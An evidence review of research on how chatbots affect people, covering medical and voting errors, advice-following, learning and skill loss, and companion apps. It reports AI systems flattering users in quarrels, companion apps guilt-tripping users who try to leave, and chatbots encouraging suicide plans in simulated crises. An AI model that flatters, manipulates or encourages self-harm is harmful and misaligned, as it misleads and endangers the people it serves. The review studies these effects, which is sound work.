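In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 222 questions worded the way people commonly type them into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians then rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They rated an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if following it could hurt the patient. They found 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of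 Llama's problematic, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They found 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so the figures might have been somewhat different with other physicians.

Many of the unsafe answers were dangerous only for certain patients. When the researchers asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested drinks including water, soup and herbal tea. That is reasonable for a six-year-old, but water can kill a young baby. The chatbot had not asked the child's age, and failing to ask for such details was the most common fault. The researchers sent one short message and rated the reply, whereas a real parent might have mentioned the child's age or asked a follow-up question.

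Draelos and colleagues point out that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions every month, so even a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers. That figure doesn't measure how many patients would be injured. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, and some people who receive an unsafe answer will ignore it or won't be in the group it endangers.

The study also compares chatbots with a standard of advice that many users would not otherwise get. Draelos and colleagues expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because physicians can examine the patient and read the medical record, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate. If they are right, a chatbot is a poor substitute for calling a doctor. But we can't tell from the study whether using a chatbot is better or worse than typing the same question into a search engine,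 as some users would otherwise have done.

Asking a second chatbot might reveal some of the errors. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions and problematic answers to nine. On the other 133, or 60%, their answers differed in quality. A mother who compared two answers would sometimes notice that they conflicted. This would help her if it led her to call a doctor, but not if she chose the answer that involved less trouble.

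The researchers collected almost all the answers in late 2024, and developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. Newer models may do well on medical tests without being equally safe in use. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations from OpenAI, because it penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians listed that particular mistake in advance. Such a list can cover only a few of the many ways to give bad medical advice.

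### Voting

Answers about voting are easier to check, since the registration deadline a chatbot gives is either right or wrong. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and two of Google's AI search features. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions in 63 closely fought races. They found large differences between products, and between answers in English and Spanish.

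In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a blog's summary of a story by the American broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or the day to vote. More than half of the faulty answers were therefore unlikely to keep anyone from voting. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

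In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A resident who believed them could have missed the deadline for registering online. But Michigan lets people register in person through election day, so she could still have voted if she found out in time. The same mistake would be more harmful in a state without that option.

Other tests have produced higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates of up to 48% on basic information. These figures are hard to compare because they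 depend on what the researchers asked and how long the answers were. For example, if answers contain 20 facts each, and each fact has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of the answers will contain at least one mistake.

Without a chatbot, some voters would check the website of their local election office, which is almost always right, but many would use Google, which now often puts an AI-written summary above its other results. A voter who gave up chatbots but read only the top of the page would often still get an AI answer. Thania Sanchez of the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, told CyberScoop that this may be one of the first elections in which AI is "just everywhere". All these tests measure wrong answers, and nobody appears to have counted the people who lost their vote because of one.

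Advice on whom to vote for is harder to assess. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the second round of the election for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Two candidates would advance, so her vote could help keep Pratt out only if it went to someone who might otherwise finish behind him. If Bass was safely ahead, voting for Raman would have been the better way to do that. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice made no difference to the result. But a user could easily follow such advice without noticing that it rested on a guess about the polls.

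### When the alternative is worse

In personal finance, following a chatbot's advice may leave people better off. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, which found that people who followed AI's advice would come closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. The advice had weaknesses, such as adjusting poorly to sudden changes in income. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations in which most users over 30 built up meaningful savings by following the advice, and many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, about 40% of the people who wrote the study's prompts had less than $10,000.

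This comparison makes the chatbot look better than it should, because the simulated users always followed its advice. Many people already know they should save more but don't, because the rent is due or the car has broken down. Still, imperfect advice can leave people better off if they would otherwise do nothing.

Chatbots also compare well with strangers online. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants in total, experts compared chatbots' advice on well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But the experts judged only the written advice, so their rankings don't show whether following it helped anyone.

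### How often people follow advice

Bad answers from chatbots matter much more if people act on them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions, presumably about their hobbies.

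People reported following serious advice nearly as often as trivial advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested, and the rate also stayed above 60% when the advice had high stakes. This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that Claude users were more likely to change its output when more depended on it. But people may find it easier to spot a faulty clause in a contract than faulty advice about their own lives, such as whether to speak to their boss. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on self-reports, so someone whose chatbot proposed six steps may have taken only the easiest one and still said they had followed the advice.

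Following the advice did not make people measurably better off. Those who had discussed personal matters felt slightly worse just after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8% of people in each group later had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and there was no sign that personal advice made this more likely. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot or asked a person instead, so it shows only that a conversation about problems was no better or worse than one about hobbies.

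The trial also doesn't show that unfiltered advice is safe, because the researchers used a second model to detect potentially harmful replies and replace them before anyone saw them. Without this filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one such reply in a single conversation. The trial is therefore best read as evidence that chatbots influence what people do. If three-quarters of people act on what a chatbot suggests, their own judgment provides little protection against its mistakes, although they might have refused to follow the replies that the filter removed.

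Repeated use may increase that influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another had access to earlier conversations, and the third had a profile based on a questionnaire. With all three, people became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice as the days went by.

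People who used the first two versions also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that uses a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. The study had no group without a chatbot, so something else may have caused the decline, such as answering the same questions twice. The difference between the versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. If a chatbot does make people less willing to ask others for advice, they may have nobody to tell them when the chatbot is wrong.

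### Flattery in a quarrel

Advice about a quarrel can be one-sided without containing a false statement, because the chatbot gets only one person's account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Reddit users can misjudge who is at fault, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements.

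They then tested the effects of such support. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who received disapproval, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

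In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. This is another reason to doubt that a notice disclosing the use of AI is enough to protect people.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval only with disapproval. If the people who received approval would have been just as reluctant to apologise without any chatbot, then flattery did them no harm, and the difference between the groups arose because criticism did the other group good. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

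Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutral replies in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who got neutral replies, and were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. This is compatible with the result from Cheng and colleagues, who measured willingness to make amends, not blame. But together the two results suggest that part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism making people more contrite. There is fairly strong evidence that flattery is worse than honest criticism, but only weak evidence that it is worse than a noncommittal reply.

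A fair comparison would also include the friend the user would have asked instead. Friends also hear one side of the story, and many take that side. But they may know the other person or remember that the same thing happened last year.

More apologies are not always better. A woman who has stood up to a bullying partner may need support, and telling her to make amends would be dangerous advice. In the experiments with imagined disputes, the forum had judged the person to be at fault, so an apology was probably due. When people discussed their own conflicts, the researchers heard only one side and had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of the reluctance to apologise may have been justified.

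### Whether approval shows that no harm was done

Users like being flattered. In the experiment on real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Ratings of real conversations with Claude show a similar preference. Some people conclude from users' approval that flattery doesn't harm them, since they are the best judges of their own good. Others reply that flattery pleases people while misleading them, so their approval is part of the problem.

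Those who trust users' judgment have a good case when the advice concerns values. A man who ends a friendship knows how it felt to him, and a researcher who counts his refusal to apologise as a bad outcome may have different priorities. Feeling understood also has value, and it was a main reason people gave for choosing Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. They may have knowingly chosen sympathy, as people do when they ring a sympathetic friend instead of a blunt one.

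But many users seem to mistake flattery for an impartial opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the researchers had instructed it to take their side. Participants who thought the source of the reply was more objective were also more strongly influenced by the reply. Someone who knows that a friend always agrees with him can discount her opinion, but he has no reason to discount the opinion of a chatbot he believes is neutral.

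People can also approve of advice that made no difference. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot's advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was just as large among people who had only talked about hobbies, and their average well-being by then was the same as that of the other participants. Some people may have felt better for other reasons and credited the chatbot.

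A user's immediate approval of an answer to a factual question should count for very little. A voter given the wrong deadline is satisfied until the clerk turns her away, and a patient who wants reassurance may prefer an answer that misses his blood clot. When the advice depends on the user's own values, approval should count for more, provided the user would still approve if they knew more of the facts. Philosophers who equate a person's good with getting what they want often add a similar condition. James Griffin, for example, argued in *Well-Being* (1986) that only informed desires count.

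Users' approval would be good evidence that a chatbot's advice did no harm if they still approved after learning that the chatbot tended to agree with them, hearing the other person's account and living with the result for six months. The case that the advice did harm would be stronger if users who were delighted at first had come to regret it by then, or if they were doing worse than people who had received franker answers.

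Existing studies fall well short of this. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about regret and found no clear difference between the versions they compared. But they asked at the end of the fifth day, when few decisions could have gone wrong, and every participant had used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who hadn't. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks, which is long enough for someone to have an awkward conversation with a boss but too short to know whether changing jobs was a mistake.

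Regret is an imperfect measure, even months later. People tend to defend choices they can't reverse, and a man who never apologised may not find out that his friend would have forgiven him. People can also regret a sensible decision that turned out badly by chance. Researchers should also record outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether two friends still speak, how soon a patient received the right diagnosis, or whether a vote was counted.

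A trial could randomly assign people facing a real decision to a flattering chatbot, a candid one or none. Researchers could ask how satisfied they were right away and six months later. If the decision involved a quarrel, they could also ask the other person. If the flattered group were still satisfied and their friendships were as healthy as everyone else's, those who trust users' own judgment would be right. If that group were the most satisfied at first but later had more regrets and fewer friends, the chatbot would have harmed them despite their early satisfaction. They might also have fewer friends but not mind, even knowing exactly how the chatbot had influenced them. More data would not settle whether they had been harmed, because that depends on whether a person's life can go worse in a way they would never regret.

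## Effects on learning and skills

A chatbot can give someone good answers and still leave them less able to manage without it. Suppose a student scores 90% on her homework with an assistant's help, then expects to score 80% on a test she takes alone but scores 50%. Her homework score measures what she can do with the assistant, her test score what she can do without it, and her prediction how able she thinks she is. To find out whether the assistant set back her learning, a researcher would have to compare her test score with those of similar students who never used one.

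Much of the research is unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 39 statistical summaries of studies on AI in education, all of them favourable. For a Stanford review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, though they may have missed a few because a language model did the first round of screening. Some of the 52 found that gains lasted up to a week, but Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether the gains last longer.

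### When the assistant does the work

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Over four maths sessions, students practised with only their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the hint version scored 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group with only books and notes, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as that group.

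The hints prevented the harm, but students' extra success in practice did not make them better at maths. The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was also right only about half the time, so some students copied its mistakes. Current assistants would rarely get such problems wrong, which removes one cause of the harm but gives students less reason to check an answer before copying it.

Adults can fail to learn in the same way. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, wrote code using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted programmers averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (SD). The assisted programmers finished only about two minutes sooner on average,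 a difference that could easily be chance. Some of them might have caught up if they had kept using the library for a month.

### Trials in ordinary classrooms

In schools, the effect of AI assistants depends a lot on how teachers use them. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini in about half their lessons. Teachers set the objectives, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. On tests written by an outside organisation, students in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile.

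Google & Fab AI equate this gain with more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is high partly because many students there learn little in a year. Students who started out stronger gained more. On the reported trend, a student who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google makes Gemini, the chatbot used in the trial. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the pair work and discussions that came with it.

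*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In some year groups, students who were behind in maths practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving answers. Other year groups kept their usual remedial sessions. The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 for students who took part for a full year. These gains were cheap, at about $15 per student a year, but they are mostly evidence that practising maths helps. Earlier research suggests that Khan Academy would have done about as much without the AI, and students made little use of the tutor. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

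The most discouraging result comes from a trial at the University of Maryland. The provost wanted the trial before offering the university's own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in sections with access than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, though that estimate was less certain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

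But only about 15% of these students ever used the assistant, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If the assistant affected only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a mid-ranked student to the bottom 1% of the class. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) finds that implausible, especially since about 40% of users had only one session. Most of the fall must have another cause. The instructors with the assistant may have graded more harshly than the others, which is quite possible with 15 instructors in each group, or students may have taken the official tool as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. The provost told Palmer that the study had no clear findings, which seems right.

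A larger university trial, with 7,200 students, found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI aids for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the aids immediately or a term later. The aids raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Some of the gain may have come from instructors tailoring the aids to what they knew was on their exams.

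In both university trials, students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. The trials therefore compare an official tool with whatever students were already doing, and can't show how students would have done without a chatbot. *StudentBench* (2026) made a clearer comparison by randomly assigning students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. On that evidence, using an AI tutor instead of a human one doesn't lower a student's score.

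### Explanations, practice and finished answers

The trials differ in what the AI did and how much students used it.

| Trial | What the AI mostly did | Use | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Gave answers | During practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | Gave hints | During practice | About the same |
| Google & Fab AI | Asked guiding questions | About 15 hours | Up 0.26 SD |
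| Oreopoulos and Low | Gave hints | A third of practice days | Up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Answered directly | 15% of students | Down 0.37 SD |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | Varied, but usually had students try first | Varied | Up 0.32 SD |

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, although neither use helps consistently. This makes sense because solving a problem requires a student to recall a method, try it and notice where it went wrong. She can skip those steps if AI gives her a finished answer, but usually not if it only explains the material.

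One study looked at students who had no guidance on how to use AI. After ChatGPT came out, students on an American maths website spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. In Chile, the economist Sebastian Gallegos found that guidance on using a course assistant for learning raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. He concludes that such guidance matters more than getting students to adopt the assistant.

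The programmers in the Anthropic experiment fit the pattern too. Those who had the assistant write their code scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored at least 65%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and people keen to learn probably ask more questions.

In other studies, delaying or modifying a chatbot's help did not improve learning. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Those who received the answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who first had to work through hints. In another study, German pupils learned no more from a chatbot with added prompts about learning strategies than from ordinary ChatGPT. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students a textbook, an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves,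 or an AI tutor they could use throughout. Access to a tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unlimited access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

Older research on worked examples makes these results less surprising. John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that students learning algebra could benefit more from studying some solved problems than from solving them all themselves. Answers may do harm mainly when they let students stop working. The students in the GPT-5 experiment were getting feedback on a task, and those preparing for Fischer and colleagues' exam had no homework to hand in, so copying would have gained them nothing. This explanation was formed after the results were known, but it could be tested. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes suitable experiments, which vary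 whether AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

### How able people feel

People are poor judges of what they have learned with AI. In Bastani and colleagues' study, students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think it had held them back, although it had, and those who used the hint version thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. In the GPT-5 experiment, students who worked through hints felt more encouraged and more independent than the others, but scored lower.

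Even very positive survey results are weak evidence. In the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues, 16 times as many students said the AI aids had improved their course as said the aids had made it worse. Exam scores rose, but formal course evaluations did not, and only two-fifths of the students answered the survey. It is also hard to tell from self-reports why Claude users felt less capable after six months. They may have lost skills, or they may have started comparing themselves with a machine.

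### When losing a skill is a harm

A programmer who never uses a library again loses nothing by having learned little about it, but she still needs to be able to catch an AI assistant's mistakes. In the Anthropic experiment, the gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging, which a programmer does when she checks AI-written code. Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton in *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills to use it effectively. A second AI can often check the code, but a programmer who can't read code has to trust that check too, and she still has to decide whether the program does what her customer wanted.

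People also need a skill when the tool may fail. Suppose a man with diabetes takes 1,000 mealtime doses of insulin a year and used to get 20 of them badly wrong. He now asks an assistant, which gets five wrong. He notices four of those errors if he can still estimate a dose himself, but takes all five wrong doses if he has forgotten how. Losing the skill therefore harms him by adding four dangerous mistakes a year, but he is still safer overall than he was before he had the assistant, as long as he can reach it.

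Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When automation handles the routine work, operators step in only when something goes wrong, so they get little practice for the situations that need the most skill. Doctors in Poland may have lost skill in a similar way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The AI was not a chatbot, and a change in workload or patients could explain the fall. But the classroom trials tested only whether people learn something new, so they can't show whether people lose skills they already have.

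It also matters whether the user chose to give up the skill. When a translator lets an assistant prepare her tax return, she has decided she would rather save the time than learn the tax rules, which is some evidence that she is better off. A twelve-year-old whose school gives him a chatbot hasn't made that choice, and he can't yet know which skills he will want. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults should protect choices a child can make only later. A school can't keep every option open, because time spent on French can't be spent on chemistry. But so many later choices depend on reading, writing and reasoning that a school should be slow to let a chatbot replace practice in them. Adults' choices are also weaker evidence of benefit if, like Bastani's students, they don't notice what they are losing.

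Research on pocket calculators supports the argument that people have always handed skills to tools, usually to their benefit. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained calculator use seemed to set average students back. So people can still learn a skill that a tool performs for them, provided that teachers keep teaching it and children don't rely on the tool too early.

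Losing a skill need not be a harm if people can still learn new ones. Fan points out that societies have recovered from earlier technological changes by forming new skills. A bookkeeper who no longer added up columns by hand, for example, could learn to use a spreadsheet. Adapting in this way would be harder if relying on chatbots made people worse at learning in general. According to Fan, existing data can't show whether this is happening across a population. The closest evidence is the finding by Liu, Christian and colleagues that a short session with an assistant made people less persistent, though perhaps only briefly.

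## Companion apps and young users

The trials of chatbots' social effects recruited adults or university students, and most tested general assistants. The small average effects they found may not apply to a 13-year-old or to someone whose chatbot plays a girlfriend.

### Products built for attachment

A conversation with a companion app has no natural end, unlike a request to shorten an email, which is finished once the email is short enough. The app gives its chatbot a name, a face and a memory of past conversations, and the chatbot may tell users it missed them. JCOTS lists other features that keep people talking, such as follow-up questions, daily login rewards and hard-to-find exit buttons. Any chatbot could have these features, but companion apps more often use avatars, claim to be sentient and engage in sexual conversations.

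Some companion apps also make it harder for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies discouraged users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept adults chatting after they had meant to stop, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

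Companies have a financial reason to encourage attachment, since attached users are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. They have less reason to encourage long conversations, because every reply costs money to generate. Under a flat monthly fee, the most profitable customer may be someone who chats little but feels too attached to cancel. But advertising and investors' interest in heavily used apps make long conversations more valuable.

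*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially, and found that people could feel very close to a chatbot without believing that it had a mind. Three-quarters of the participants named a general assistant as their companion.

Children have less experience than adults to judge a chatbot by. Suppose a 13-year-old girl quarrels with her best friend, who ignores her for three days. She may learn that a friendship can survive a quarrel if she makes the first move, but she may not bother if she spends that time with a companion chatbot that never takes offence. An adult has been through many such quarrels and has a better idea of what the chatbot can't offer. JCOTS adds that children's impulse control and critical thinking are still developing, which may make them easier to manipulate.

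A child's choice to use a companion app is weaker evidence that it is good for her than an adult's choice would be. Mill's argument for leaving people alone doesn't cover children. Her parents can decide for her, but only if they know she is using the app and what it does. Age is a rough guide, though. The American Psychological Association points out that adolescents of the same age can react very differently to the same content.

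### How many young people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as a companion. JCOTS cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. In a Pew survey the same year, 9% of teenagers used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT. In a British survey that helps explain the gap, 79% of teenagers had used a companion, but their favourite was ChatGPT. The share of teenagers who use an app built to encourage emotional attachment is probably much closer to Pew's 9% than to 72%.

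Fewer young people ask AI for help with their mental health. Researchers at RAND and Harvard estimated from a survey that 13% of young Americans, or about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The figure was 22% among those aged 18 and over.

### Safety tests with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically test an unproven chatbot on suicidal teenagers, so they use a language model to play the teenager. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two companion apps and four general assistants. Most of the study's researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. The team created six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one planning suicide. They collected 960 conversations, each with 20 messages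 from the simulated user.

A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan, confirming a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people. One reply could contain several. The table's averages for Gemini and for Character.AI's three characters combine the paper's published figures.

| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
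|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 17.4 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 15.9 | 85% |
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 15.1 | 93% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% |

The products also responded differently as the crisis became more serious. When the simulated user was planning suicide instead of only thinking about it, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10%. Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%, and Replika's average number of harmful behaviours rose from 6 to 18. The companion apps were often sympathetic but rarely referred the user to help.

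Grok is a general assistant, yet it did about as badly as Replika. This supports JCOTS's view that lawmakers should not treat companion apps as a separate category. But all the companion apps did badly, while three of the four assistants did much better. An earlier test that JCOTS describes found a similar gap in simulated adolescent health crises, where general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps 22%.

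The exact scores in the Singapore test deserve some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 may also have been lenient towards GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. The researchers tested only three of the tens of millions of characters on Character.AI, and one of those was designed to be a bully. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chat, so its results for the teenage characters apply only to teenagers who get around the ban.

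Tests like these measure what products do in situations that researchers choose, not how often users are hurt. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to nine simulated vulnerable users as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders discussed ways to make up for having eaten. The researchers wrote these scenarios because such subjects might not come up on their own. If one real conversation in 500 is about such a subject, Replika's overall rate of harmful replies would be far below 15.2%. Because the users were simulated, the study also can't show whether a harmful reply would have hurt a real person, who might have ignored it or called a friend.

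### What happens to real companion users

Companion apps can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people continued to feel less lonely after each day's conversation. This relief is particularly valuable to someone who has nobody else to talk to. But a user can get it from every conversation and still end the year with fewer friends.

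*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of Character.AI users, looked for that kind of change by surveying 1,182 users and then 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship in their own words rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using them and to confide in them later.

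Heavy early use had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect link, in that people heavily involved at the start tended to stay involved, and people involved at the end had lower well-being. This link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of early use. By comparison, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation experiment.

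The researchers think chatbots lower well-being by taking time away from other people, since those most involved with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people may just as well have turned to chatbots because they had lost touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey. The study makes it less likely that Character.AI did these users great harm on average, but it can't show whether it did a small amount.

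Sahandi and Banks found that people who felt closer to their chatbot also felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness in general. A man may feel that his companion cares about him and still be lonely because nobody has invited him anywhere for months.

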